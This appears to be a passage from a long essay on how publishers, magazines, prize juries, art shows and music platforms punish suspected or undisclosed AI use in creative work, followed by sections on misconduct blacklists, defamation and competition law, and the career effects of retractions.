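Ballard's explanation may not protect her from a claim under the contract. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) argues that the person named on the cover is responsible for what is inside, whoever wrote it, unless the text changed drastically after she sold it. A strict warranty likewise holds an author responsible regardless of fault. Denmark's misconduct board, by contrast, cleared the researchers whose consultants had supplied invented references, because misconduct requires fault. Hachette also asks authors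 to disclose AI use. If Ballard's account is true, she could not have disclosed AI use she did not know about, and she may have broken her warranty without deceiving anyone.

Hachette made the decision itself. Published accounts do not describe any hearing or appeal, and McIlroy complained that the company had cancelled Ballard without giving her a chance to defend herself publicly. Hachette has not said definitively in public whether AI wrote the book. Ballard has taken her social media accounts offline, and no result of the legal action she mentioned has become public.

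### *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, had never published a novel when 14 publishers bid for his crime story about a fixer. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won. *$2.5 million book deal canceled over A.I. suspicions (This week in books)* (Bransford, 2026) cites a trade report that valued the deal at $2.5 million for two books. Other estimates range from $2 million to $4 million. Film and television producers were also interested.

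His agents at Europa Content say they asked him about AI while they were offering the book to publishers, and he assured them he had not used it in writing or editing. After an editor raised concerns, the agents say they questioned him again and parts of his account changed. They withdrew the book on 29 July 2026. In an email to publishers, which The InSneider's *AI Scandal Rocks Publishing World* printed, they wrote that they could not "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved".

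The email does not say that a machine wrote the novel. Marc Gerald, Falade's main agent, says the agency never ran it through a detector. Some trade publications reportedly did, and one of the resulting reports listed 46 em dashes and 18 sentences built on the pattern "not X, but Y". These counts prove very little without comparable counts from Falade's other work.

Falade denies that AI wrote any of the book. He says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about its development. He acknowledges running a model on his own computer for research, including questions about the chemistry of disposing of a body. If he first said he had not used AI and later mentioned this research, his account could have changed without his lying about the prose. But the agents have not said publicly which answers changed. Falade also says that nobody asked him about AI, which contradicts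 the agents' account. If they discussed it in writing, those messages could settle whether he was asked.

Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents, not the publisher, pulled out. Agents are supposed to protect their client, and these gave up a commission of probably at least $300,000, which suggests their doubts were serious. However, agents also need editors to trust the manuscripts they send, so keeping a client under suspicion could cost them more than one commission. Their decision is therefore better evidence of what they feared than of how Falade wrote the book.

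Falade could not appeal that decision, though he told The InSneider that the publisher was still willing to hear his side. He believes the accusations are racially motivated. He has hired a lawyer and says he will keep trying to publish the novel. The InSneider expected that he would have to return Minotaur's money, but the terms for ending the deal are not public.

### A book with proven errors stays on sale

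An imprint of BenBella Books published Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* in 2026. In May, *The New York Times* reported that it contained invented or misattributed quotations. One, attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, compared a language model to a mirror, but Swisher said she "never said that". According to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026), the book also attributed false quotations to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett.

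Rosenbaum had said in the acknowledgements that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He apologised, took "full responsibility" and promised corrections in future editions. The publisher is not reported to have withdrawn the book. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics the Shaky Future of Truth* reports that a detector classified 53% of the book as AI-generated. If the detector was right, that is more than ten times the Guild's suggested limit.

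The book with the clearest proof of false content kept its publisher, while Ballard and Falade lost theirs without any public finding. Disclosure plausibly explains part of the difference, since BenBella could hardly say that Rosenbaum had hidden his use of AI. BenBella can also replace a false quotation in the next edition, whereas removing AI-generated prose from a novel could mean rewriting much of it.

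But disclosing AI use does not excuse false quotations. A reader who learns from the acknowledgements that an author used ChatGPT will still assume that he checked what Swisher said. Inventing her words also harms her in a way that an AI-written simile would not. If publishers punish only concealment, an author can avoid the penalty with one sentence at the back of the book and still mislead readers about facts.

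### Is suspicion enough?

Critics accuse publishers of punishing authors without proof. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, asked Publishers Weekly how authors who have not used AI are supposed to prove it. SmarterArticles complains that Falade's case had "no tribunal, no standard of proof, no appeal". Publishers can reply that publishing a novel is a business decision and nobody has a right to a book deal.

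That reply is correct for a manuscript the publisher has not bought. It is less convincing once there is a contract, because the publisher has made promises too. To recover the advance because the author lied about AI, the publisher would normally have to persuade a court that the author more likely than not lied. That standard is well below the "beyond reasonable doubt" that Dutch universities need, but it requires more than a suspicion based on the prose. A publisher with weaker evidence can often still drop the book if it lets the author keep the advance.

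Cancelling suspect books can be a good business decision and still hurt many innocent authors. Suppose a publisher thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot wrote much of a novel. Publishing it risks bad publicity, returned copies and a disputed copyright, so it may be sensible to cancel. But if the publisher's estimates are accurate, seven out of ten authors it drops at that level of suspicion wrote their own books. The low standard is defensible as a way to limit losses, but it doesn't justify telling the public or other publishers that the author cheated.

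The cautious wording of these announcements may be partly meant to avoid a libel suit, but it does little to protect the author. Wall notes that withdrawing *Shy Girl* looks like confirmation of guilt even if Hachette only had doubts. An author can answer a specific accusation about one chapter much more easily than a statement that someone can no longer authenticate her book.

The Canadian publisher Boréal cut ties with the Haitian Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien in October 2026 and will not reprint his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* or publish his future books. Brinsa's *A Publisher Has Lost Trust in Its Novelist Over AI* reports that Boréal first tried to document with him how he had written the novel, then commissioned an outside examination when he said he would provide no more material. The examination found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some drafts, which Boréal said contradicted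 his repeated assurances that he had never used AI to create the novel. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its planned spring 2027 edition over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

Orélien says he used AI for research and denies that it wrote any sentence of the novel. Boréal acknowledged that it could not establish how much he had used it. It also did not name the examiner or publish the tags, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from a chatbot's prose or from something more trivial. Still, Boréal asked him first, looked for evidence beyond the style, and gave a reason he could dispute. It said he had given false assurances, which requires less proof than a claim that AI wrote the book.

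Drafts do not always settle whether an author used AI. Friedman's *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (2026) describes an author whose agent dropped her in November after a British publisher ran her manuscript through the detector Pangram. She had offered 11 drafts, character notes and plot plans. In what appears to be the same case, The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denies using AI for *Wild Horse Country* and says she also has handwritten notes. Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, argues that this material proves little because a writer can use AI throughout revision. But 11 drafts that change slowly and in idiosyncratic ways are more likely to come from someone who wrote the book herself, so an agent should at least read them before deciding.

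The Authors Guild asks authors to be open about using AI in its October 2026 guidance, *AI Best Practices for Publishers*. As Brinsa summarises it, publishers should have written AI policies and should not accuse an author or cancel a contract because of a detector result alone. The Guild also opposes requiring writers to use software that logs their work. That protects their privacy but leaves an innocent author with less evidence in a dispute. Clear rules at the start would help more, since "Did you use AI?" can mean anything from looking up a poison to generating a chapter.

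Nobody knows how often publishers act on suspicions of AI use. Friedman (2026), in *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, thinks the online panic bears little resemblance to what happens at agencies and publishing houses. The public cases are few and inconsistent. *The Atlantic* reported that H. M. Wolfe's bestseller *Daggermouth* showed signs of AI use, citing a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University that relied on Pangram. Wolfe denies it. Her publisher, Simon & Schuster, stood by her and said that nobody should draw conclusions from tools known to produce false positives.

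Simon & Schuster's position was fairer to the author than Hachette's was to Ballard, but also more profitable. Chakrabarty asked why a publisher would drop such a successful book. *Shy Girl* had sold 1,800 print copies in Britain, while *Daggermouth* had consistently topped bestseller lists. Two cases are not enough to show that sales decided the outcome, and the publishers may have had different evidence. But without a written standard, an author cannot tell whether her publisher based its decision on the evidence or on sales.

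## Exclusion from art shows, prizes and online markets

Creative communities punish passing off mostly without courts, because a comedy club, convention or prize jury usually has no obligation to accept anyone's next piece of work. A publisher that drops a novelist, by contrast, has a contract to consider. Venues and organizers turn the offender away, colleagues refuse to work with them, and someone makes the offence public.

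### How comedians punish joke theft

The best-known study of such a system, Oliar and Sprigman's *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)* (2008), examines how stand-up comedians protect their jokes when copyright hardly helps them. A lawsuit costs far more than most jokes are worth, and copyright protects the wording of a joke but not the idea, so a thief can rephrase it. The two law professors spent nearly a year on research and interviews, according to UVA Magazine, and found that comedians had developed their own rules.

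Stand-up comedy's rules are in some ways stricter than copyright, because they protect the idea of a joke as well as its words. If two comedians work out a joke together, it belongs to the one who thought of the premise. But comedians punish only taking without permission, so a comedian can buy a joke from a writer and perform it without naming him.

A comedian who suspects theft usually talks to the other person first. If that fails, she tells her colleagues, who may ridicule the suspect in public or refuse to share a bill with him. *Does Equity Pass the Laugh Test?*, a published reply to the study, notes that booking agents also enforce the norm. A suspect loses work when an agent refuses to book him, even if no one has proved the theft.

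Oliar and Sprigman say these norms led comedians to put much more effort into original material. The reply suggests causation probably ran both ways. Comedians were moving from interchangeable one-liners to stories about their own lives, and a stolen story is easier to recognise. Interviews can't show how often the system punishes an innocent comedian or misses a guilty one.

The system works badly against people who do not depend on other comedians. In February 2007 Joe Rogan confronted Carlos Mencia, who had his own television show, on stage at a Los Angeles club and accused him of stealing material, which Mencia denied. A video of the argument drew more than two million views, but Mencia's show stayed on the air into the following year. Rogan, by his own account, lost his agent and his place at the club. Pham asks in *Standing Up for Stand-Up* whether the norms still work now that jokes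 circulate on social media, where people who repost them may never need a booking.

Another objection is that a community can forbid things the law deliberately allows. A reply published alongside *Who's In the Club?* warns that people are using customs to expand intellectual property law. That concern is even stronger with AI, because a comedian who performed a chatbot's jokes would have taken nothing from a colleague in the usual sense, and under the rule on bought jokes he might not have to credit anyone. Many other creative communities now exclude AI-generated work anyway, for reasons that go well beyond deception.

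### Three older precedents

The pop duo Milli Vanilli, Rob Pilatus and Fab Morvan, won the Grammy for best new artist in February 1990. That November their producer, Frank Farian, admitted that neither had sung on their album. The Recording Academy withdrew the prize within days and left it vacant. Their American label dropped them and stopped selling the album, and a court settlement let buyers claim small refunds. Farian, who had organised the deception, continued to produce hit records.

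The Milli Vanilli case is the closest of the older cases to undisclosed AI use, because the offence was false credit. The real singers had been paid, and nobody had copied anyone's song. If the sleeve had named the real singers, the Academy would have had no reason to take back a prize, although it might never have awarded one.

The other two cases involved copied pictures. In October 2005, readers of the manga artist Yuki Suetsugu posted panels from her series *Flower of Eden* next to near-identical ones from Takehiko Inoue's basketball manga *Slam Dunk*. She admitted tracing them and apologised. Her publisher, Kodansha, stopped her current series and withdrew all her books from sale. She later returned to the profession.

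In March 2021 the artist Kitt Lapeña recognised his own fan drawing of a dragon in an illustration by Jason Felix for the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. Felix acknowledged using it. The game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, suspended future work with him but still released the card, which had already gone to print. Kodansha, by contrast, removed an artist's entire output.

Anyone could check these accusations by comparing the two works, as with copied prose. Both cases are therefore better precedents for penalising AI use than for proving it.

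### Magazines that ban the sender

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, pays 12 cents a word and accepts stories from unknown writers. Before ChatGPT, it typically caught about ten plagiarised submissions a month. It banned around 100 people in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first three weeks of February. Willison (2023), summarising a post by the editor, Neil Clarke, put the February bans at 38% of submissions. Clarke then closed the magazine to new stories until March.

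Clarke blamed people who promote writing with AI as an easy "side hustle". "These are not skillfully written submissions," he told Fortune (2023). At the time, Clarkesworld excluded stories "written, co-written, or assisted by AI", a rule quoted in PC Gamer's *Major sci-fi magazine halts submissions due to flood of stories*. The prohibition now also covers editing and publishing, according to *Clarkesworld Magazine*, the magazine's entry in CLMP's directory of literary publishers.

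These bans are closer to spam control than to punishment. No small magazine could give 500 people a hearing in three weeks, and somebody who wanted quick money can try another magazine or come back under a different name. A ban is much more serious for a new writer who is wrongly accused, because few other magazines pay as well and accept stories from anyone. Clarke has understandably declined to explain how he recognises machine-written stories, since that would help the senders, but this means a wrongly banned writer can't answer the evidence.

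Uncanny Magazine, another science fiction and fantasy magazine, also rejects all stories written with AI, but bars only authors who did not disclose it. Authors who disclose it can still submit other stories. Few people will submit a story they know the magazine will reject, so the rule probably matters most to authors who made minor use of AI and are unsure whether it counts.

### The Nebula Awards and their two rules in one day

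Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) vote on its Nebula Awards. On 19 December 2025, SFWA (2025) told members about a rule that excluded works "wholly written" with a language model. Authors who had used one at any point had to disclose it, and the ballot would describe that use so voters could decide how much it mattered.

Members objected to the Nebula Awards rule, and the SFWA board changed it the same day in two votes. *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025) printed the old and new wording together. Works written even partly by a language model became ineligible. Authors still had to disclose using one at any point in the writing process, but under the new rule "those works will be disqualified". Three days later the board apologised for its approach and wording. SFWA also said that works created by language models do not count towards membership.

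The new rule can penalize writers for being honest about their AI use. A novelist who admits asking a chatbot to suggest names for a spaceship may lose her nomination, while one who had it draft three chapters and denies it will keep hers unless someone can prove otherwise, which Friedman (2025) points out is hard to do. The writer Erin Underwood argued in an open letter that some uses should not affect eligibility. Jason Sanford, who reports on the science fiction community, warned against a "witch hunt" in which people dissect every story for signs of AI use.

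Another weakness of the new rule appeared in its first awards, when finalists who didn't answer the question about language models kept nominations they would have lost by answering yes. In March 2026, SFWA (2026) marked six nominations, including the films *Sinners* and *Superman*, as provisional because the finalists had not yet accepted or answered the question. The six still had not provided a statement when SFWA (2026) announced the winners in June. They had stayed on the ballot, but none of them won.

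The Nebulas have the clearest appeal procedure of the gatekeepers discussed here. Under SFWA's *Complete Nebula Awards® Rules*, a commissioner decides whether a work is eligible, and a committee of three hears appeals. An author who still disagrees can apply to the board, which votes on the case if two of its members think an appeal is justified. Board members who are finalists must step aside.

### *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*

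The Indie Game Awards, run by the small company Six One Indie, excluded games that used generative AI in any way. ScreenHub's *The Indie Game Awards 2025* reported when nominations opened that such games were "strictly ineligible". On 18 December 2025 the awards named *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, both game of the year and best debut. Two days later the organisers withdrew both prizes and gave them to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*.

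Straw's *Indie Game Awards Disqualifies Clair Obscur* quotes the organisers' statement that Sandfall's representatives had agreed, when they entered the game, that nobody had used generative AI to develop it. On the day of the ceremony, the studio confirmed that it had used generative AI. GamesBeat reports that the game launched in April with some AI-generated assets, which the studio replaced within five days.

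It is not clear that anyone at Sandfall meant to deceive the organisers. Bang Premier's *Clair Obscur* notes that François Meurisse, the studio's co-founder and producer, had acknowledged limited use of AI earlier that year. A studio trying to hide its use of AI would be unlikely to have done that. Whoever entered the game may not have known about the AI assets, or may have thought that removed assets did not count. The organisers could also have found Meurisse's remarks before the vote.

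Still, the rule covered any use of AI, so the organisers did not need to prove dishonesty. An accurate answer would have kept the game out of the competition. Windows Central argued that rules this rigid will exclude more games as AI tools become standard. That is probably true, but a small prize can reasonably be reserved for games made without AI if the organisers say so in advance, as they did here.

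The same organisers withdrew an award for the game *Chantey* that year for a reason unrelated to AI. Kotaku reports that they objected to the business ties of ModRetro, a company connected with the game, and stressed that the decision did not reflect on its developer.

Other juries did not follow. *Clair Obscur* had already won game of the year at the much larger Game Awards, and in April 2026 it won three BAFTAs, including best game, according to BAFTA's *Winners announced* (2026). That June it also won the Nebula for game writing, which disqualifies any work that used a language model in the writing process. The two decisions are compatible because the Nebula rule covers the script, while the assets that Sandfall replaced were art. SFWA's list does not mark the game as missing a statement, so the studio had presumably told SFWA that it did not use a language model to write the script.

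### Art shows

Until January 2026, San Diego Comic-Con allowed AI-generated pictures in its art show if they were clearly marked as AI-produced and not for sale. That rule had been in force for two years. The new one bans material created "either partially or wholly" by AI and makes the art show's coordinator the "sole judge of acceptability". Cartoon Brew quotes both rules, and 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback* reports that the organisers made the change after artists protested.

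Comic-Con's old rule dealt with passing off fairly well, because visitors who saw the label would know what the picture was and nobody could make money from it. The protests must therefore have been about something other than deception. Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026) describes an "outcry against the technology" and the fear of a slippery slope if AI pictures hung beside human ones. A label does little for artists who worry that image generators are taking their commissions.

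The new rule provides for removing a picture, but its text does not ban the person who submitted it. Other conventions have gone further. At Dragon Con in Atlanta in 2025, organisers reportedly made a vendor accused of selling AI art leave, with police present. An artist who loses a stall halfway through a convention can lose the rent, travel costs and most of the expected sales, so a wrong decision there does more damage than wrongly removing a picture from an exhibition.

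Bleeding Cool's *After Two Years Of No-One Noticing, SDCC Changes Its A.I. Art Policy* notes that Comic-Con already barred AI art from Artists' Alley, where artists sell directly to visitors. The old art show rule drew almost no attention for two years, which suggests that few people had used it. The new ban may matter more as a signal to working artists than for the number of pictures it keeps out.

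Some art prizes have accepted disclosed AI work. In 2022 Jason Allen won the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had generated with Midjourney, and he named the program on his entry. Judges later said they had not known that Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway, and he kept it. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of another competition. The jury gave it third place, but the organisers disqualified it when he revealed that it was not AI-generated.

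### Bandcamp

On 13 January 2026, Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell recordings directly to listeners, banned music that AI generates "wholly or in substantial part" and any use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles, according to *AI-Generated Music* (2026) by the law firm CMS. The announcement, reprinted by FlowingData (2026), described musicians as more than "mere producers of sound" and as members of a community.

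Bandcamp's rule is milder than Comic-Con's because it applies only when AI generates a "substantial part" of the music. It should not affect a singer who uses software to remove the hum from a recording, but it does bar people from uploading music they generated from a prompt. Bandcamp did not specify a percentage, so a musician who writes a song herself but generates the drums cannot be sure whether it is allowed. Telling buyers about the drums would not settle the question, because the rule depends on how much AI contributed.

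Kircelli (2026), in *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music from its platform*, reports that Bandcamp will also remove music it only suspects of being AI-generated. The announcement set out no appeal procedure. The standard is similar to a publisher's when declining a manuscript, but the musician may already have an audience and sales on the site, and those sales stop when the recording is removed.

Bandcamp moved quickly because of the volume of machine-made music. Relix's *Bandcamp Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) cites an estimate by the streaming service Deezer that 50,000 fully AI-generated songs arrived on its platform every day in November 2025, more than 24% of all uploads. Unlike Bandcamp, Deezer labels such songs and leaves them out of its recommendations but does not remove them all. Listeners can see which songs are labeled as AI-generated, and a musician whose song Deezer labels by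 mistake loses visibility but can still offer it.

### When disclosure does not help

Most of these gatekeepers would exclude AI-generated work even if its maker were completely open about it:

| Gatekeeper | What it removes | Would disclosure have helped? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarkesworld* | The story and its sender | No; AI-assisted stories are ineligible | None announced |
| *Uncanny* | The story, and the author if she concealed AI use | It saves the author but not the story | None announced |
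| Nebula Awards | The work's eligibility | No; disclosure leads to disqualification | To a committee, then the board |
| Indie Game Awards | The nomination and any prize | No, but the studio would have avoided a false declaration | None announced |
| San Diego Comic-Con art show | The picture | Under the old rule, but not since January 2026 | None; the coordinator is sole judge |
| Bandcamp | The recording | No, if AI made a substantial part | None announced |

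Unlike shows and prizes that ban AI entirely, universities and journals often accept some AI use if the author declares it, as the Rotterdam student's programme did. A total ban is easier to explain because nobody has to decide how much help is too much, but it gives people who used a little AI a strong reason not to disclose it.

The Independent Games Festival (IGF) has no such ban, but in November 2026 nineteen of its jurors announced that they would not vote for any game that used generative AI in any capacity, including for code. In their statement, printed in *Some IGF Judges Are 'Declining To Vote For Any Game'* (Plunkett, 2026), they cite harm to the environment, to workers and to the people whose work trained the models without their consent. The festival approved the statement's release and had told jurors they could vote according to their own values, but the nineteen do not speak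 for the festival or the rest of the jury.

According to *Big Walk's LLM Disclosure Could Cost It Votes at the IGF Awards* (Kicevski, 2026), the Australian studio House House may lose votes for *Big Walk* because it disclosed that it had used a language model. House House has not passed anything off. Jurors are entitled to vote as they choose, and their objections to AI do not depend on whether a developer was honest. But a studio that had made a similar game and hidden its use of a language model would keep all nineteen potential votes, so next year's entrants will presumably see a reason not to disclose.

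The pledge isn't blacklisting, because all nineteen jurors serve the same festival and each controls only one vote. The jurors knew that signers could face exclusion too. They wrote that some colleagues did not feel able to sign the statement for fear of "professional blowback".

### Artists wrongly accused

In December 2022 the moderators of Reddit's main art forum, which then had more than 20 million members, banned the Vietnamese illustrator Ben Moran because they thought one of his paintings was AI-generated. He offered to show them the layered working file. A moderator replied that it didn't matter whether he had made the painting himself, because it looked like AI, and advised him to find another style.

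Public accusations can also reach an artist through a client. In December 2023 a YouTuber claimed that a picture of a dwarf for *Dungeons & Dragons* was AI-generated. The game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, checked with the artist, Nestor Ossandón, and defended him, and the YouTuber withdrew the accusation and apologised. A few weeks later critics made the same complaint about a Wizards advertisement for Magic cards. Wizards again insisted that a person had made the image, but admitted within days that some parts came from AI.

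The critics were wrong about the first picture and right about the second. The cases differed in the evidence of how each image was made, which the client could obtain much more easily than people looking at the finished picture. Like a novelist's drafts, working files help show how a work was made, but someone can fake them, in this case by painting over an AI image layer by layer.

Game developers face similar suspicion. Slashdot's *Do Gamers Hate AI?* quotes a *New York* magazine column about the publisher of the *Postal* series, which dropped plans to publish a new game in December 2025 after fans spotted what they took to be AI-generated material in the trailer. The developer denied using AI to make the game. According to the column, anger over generative AI is also affecting games made without it. After *Blue Prince* received the prize that *Clair Obscur* had lost, some readers claimed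 that it had also been made with AI. Its publisher, Raw Fury, denied this, and the game kept its award.

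## Shared blacklists, lasting damage and return

A ban usually applies only to the outlet that imposed it. An author suspended from arXiv can still send the paper to a journal, and an illustrator turned away from one convention can rent a table at another. Exclusion spreads further when outlets share a blacklist, or when a search for the person's name reveals what happened.

### Lists that outlets share

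IEEE, an engineering association that publishes about 200 journals and magazines and the proceedings of many conferences, keeps Prohibited Participants List. IEEE's *PSPB Operations Manual* (2024) explains that the list gives each offender's name, email address, affiliation and length of ban. IEEE shares it with the volunteers who handle submissions, and they must keep it confidential. For a first offence, the ban depends mainly on how much the author copied word for word without credit:

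| Share of the article copied | Ban from publishing |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | Up to five years, in all IEEE publications |
| Over 20% and up to 50% | Up to three years, in all IEEE publications |
| Up to 20% | None if the author apologises in writing; otherwise one or two years, in the publication concerned |

Persistent offenders in the first two rows can receive a lifetime ban. IEEE's branches can also ask to see the list when choosing people for awards or senior editorial posts. The list can affect co-authors too. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Author education option in a plagiarism case* includes a template letter for telling authors that IEEE has rejected their paper because one of them is on the list.

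IEEE runs all these publications, so its list isn't quite a blacklist in the strict sense, though the effect on an electrical engineer might be much the same. IEEE requires authors to disclose AI-generated content, but its scale measures copying and doesn't fit text that copies nobody. To ban someone for undisclosed use, IEEE would probably have to rely on its general power to penalise misconduct.

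China's system is much closer to a true blacklist. In 2022 the science ministry and 21 other government bodies issued a code on research dishonesty, republished by Peking University Health Science Center, that covers offences including plagiarism and ghostwritten papers. China Policy's *disciplinary code for scientific research dishonesty made public* reports that serious offenders go into a database and that central and local authorities will discipline them jointly. China Services Info's *Ministry kicks off a campaign to crack down on misconduct* adds that officials will check the database when researchers apply for projects. In one case reported by Times Higher Education, the science ministry named four researchers who had used plagiarised material in funding proposals, barred them from government-backed projects for three years and added them to the database.

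An earlier Chinese memorandum extended the consequences beyond research to bank loans and public jobs. Under it, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, offenders would also be unable to found start-ups or work with companies. Max Lu, an engineer who had advised the Chinese government on science policy, doubted that the government would have enough qualified people to enforce so many "very draconian" rules. Like China's Degree Law, the 2022 code covers ghostwriting but doesn't mention AI.

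Some publishers share names more casually. AIJR, a small academic publisher, names people it has barred on its *Banned Authors* page and tells other publishers they may use the list "for extra care". If AIJR bars an author for sending one article to several journals at once, editors she has never dealt with could hold that against her. It is unknown whether any other publisher uses the list.

Journal editors more often share suspicions than bans. After editors solved two large fraud cases in anaesthesia by comparing notes, COPE published guidance in 2015. In *Sharing of Information Among Editors-in-Chief Regarding Possible Misconduct*, Yentis tells editors to ask the author first. They should contact other journals only if the author doesn't answer, the answer is inadequate or the problem seems to affect more than one journal. Even then, they should tell only editors who may know something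 relevant, stick to facts, and preferably state that they are not accusing anyone. Such a message justifies checking the receiving journal's files, but not yet rejecting the author's next paper.

Trade publishers, literary agents and art fairs are not known to keep a common list of offenders, and they may not need one if news of a case gets out. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its own edition of Thélyson Orélien's novel after Boréal dropped him and the news became public.

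### Records that anyone can search

The Retraction Watch database listed more than 26,000 retracted papers by May 2021, and anyone can search it by author. A hiring committee can look up candidates there, and may not read far enough to learn whether the journal retracted a paper for misconduct or an honest mistake.

Official findings of misconduct can also remain public after the penalty ends. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, publishes the names of researchers currently under sanction. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study examines sanctions for misconduct in the USA* reports that a three-year funding ban was the most common sanction in 343 cases from 1993 to 2023. McCook explained in *Life After Fraud* (2009) that a name is removed from the list when the sanction ends, but the finding remains online in newsletters and reports.

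Scientific American's *Do permanent records of scientific misconduct findings interfere with rehabilitation?* quotes Richard Gallagher, then editor of The Scientist, who argued that search engines unfairly ruin a career "just as surely as if the punishment were a lifetime ban". Others want a permanent record. In *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, a survey of young American scientists, this was the third most common suggestion for people who distort the scientific record, after retraction and dismissal.

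Confidentiality also harms people. A policy maker interviewed for *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* said that European offenders often move to a new university that knows nothing about the case. Their new colleagues then have no chance to check their work. Publicity can also hurt innocent people. *A scoping review of the literature featuring research ethics and research integrity* notes that an accusation can damage a person's reputation even if an inquiry later clears them.

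### Legal limits on acting together

Publishers have told COPE that they fear defamation claims if editors exchange suspicions. A true statement is generally not defamatory, and English and American law give some protection to a warning sent in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it. That protection is easier to lose if the sender circulates the warning widely or knows it is false.

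American law also protects opinions based on disclosed facts. Francesca Gino, a Harvard professor, sued the university and three bloggers after they questioned the data in some of her papers, and she denied falsifying anything. In *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2024), a federal judge dismissed her defamation claims but let part of her contract case against Harvard continue. The bloggers had published their evidence, so readers could judge it for themselves. A list that gives only "banned for misconduct" as its explanation is harder to defend as opinion because it doesn't disclose the underlying facts.

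Data protection law restricts lists of people even if every entry is true. Under European rules, whoever keeps such a list needs a lawful basis, must normally tell the people on it, and must correct mistakes. European regulators published a working document on blacklists in 2002. The best-known British case is the Consulting Association, which kept secret files on 3,213 construction workers and let building firms check applicants against them. The data protection regulator shut it down in 2009. Its manager, Ian Kerr, was fined only £5,000 because the charge was failing to register as a data controller. Several construction firms later paid compensation to hundreds of workers. A shared list of suspected AI users would at least have to be open to the people named on it. IEEE keeps its list confidential but writes to authors about the decision against them.

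Competition law is the most serious obstacle to a list shared by rival publishers. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers got thousands of shops to promise not to sell cheaper manufacturers' copies of its members' designs. It circulated the names of shops that refused so that its members would not supply them. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), holding that even if copying a dress had been illegal, rivals could not organise a private boycott to stop it.

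Publishers that agreed to reject every author on a shared list would be in a similar position, although a court today might give more weight to the benefits of keeping fraudulent research out of journals. The rule applies to agreements between separate businesses, so it would be hard to use against IEEE for enforcing bans across its own journals, or against a publisher that reads about a scandal and independently decides not to work with the author.

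### What happens to careers

Even without a shared blacklist, colleagues may stop trusting someone. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, in *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), compared American biomedical scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. After the retraction, citations to the scientists' earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group. Citations fell more for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones, but only when the retraction involved misconduct. Other researchers apparently decided for themselves that the earlier work was less reliable than they had thought.

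In *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023) studied who stops publishing altogether. They linked 4,578 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 to 14,579 authors, leaving out people with several retractions. Of the authors who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% had done so in the year of the retraction or the year before. The share among all retracted authors is lower, because many were still active in 2020 and the 45.9% excludes them.

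Many people leave research without any scandal, especially after a doctorate, so Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 authors who had a retraction with others of the same gender and discipline and with similar publication records. The authors with a retraction left earlier than their matches. Those within three years of their first paper were particularly likely to leave. Women made up 30% of those who left around the time of the retraction and 25.5% of those who stayed longer.

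Over the next five years, the authors who kept publishing after a retraction retained more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones than similar authors without a retraction, though the collaborators they retained were less senior and less productive. But this comparison leaves out authors who stopped publishing, and those who continued may have been more determined or better supported from the start.

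Most authors in that study had not been found guilty of anything, whereas Redman and Merz (2008) followed 43 scientists whom the ORI had found guilty of misconduct between 1994 and 2001. Wayne State University's *Scientific Misconduct* (2008) reports that they received an average of 2.5 sanctions each and that two-thirds lost access to federal grants and contracts. Redman and Merz traced 28 of them. Of the 23 who had worked at universities, 10 were still in academia and 8 had moved to industry.

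Katsnelson's *Does fraud mean career death?* reports that, of 37 people whose publication records were found, 19 still published at least one paper a year and 12 had stopped completely. Average output fell from 2.1 papers a year to 1.0. Seven people agreed to an interview and described severe personal and financial hardship. Several said they had wanted to appeal but couldn't afford to. Redman thought these seven were "probably survivors", so the others may have fared worse.

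In *Life After Research Misconduct* (2017), Galbraith searched for later work by 284 researchers sanctioned by the ORI and found some for 134 of them, or 47%. A single later paper could be enough to count as research activity, so the 47% includes people whose careers had barely survived. The 134 had together received more than $123 million in federal support. According to The Scientist's *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million*, 17 researchers won $101 million of it from the NIH, an average of nearly $6 million each.

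*Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (2014) reported a bleaker figure, a median fall of 91.8% in publications after an ORI finding. Redman and Merz reported averages, which a few researchers who remain productive can raise, while a median is less affected by them. The 2014 study also focused on cases that led to retractions, which are probably more serious. Together, the studies suggest that a misconduct finding ends many research careers and reduces the output of most researchers who continue, but that Gallagher was wrong to call ruin inevitable.

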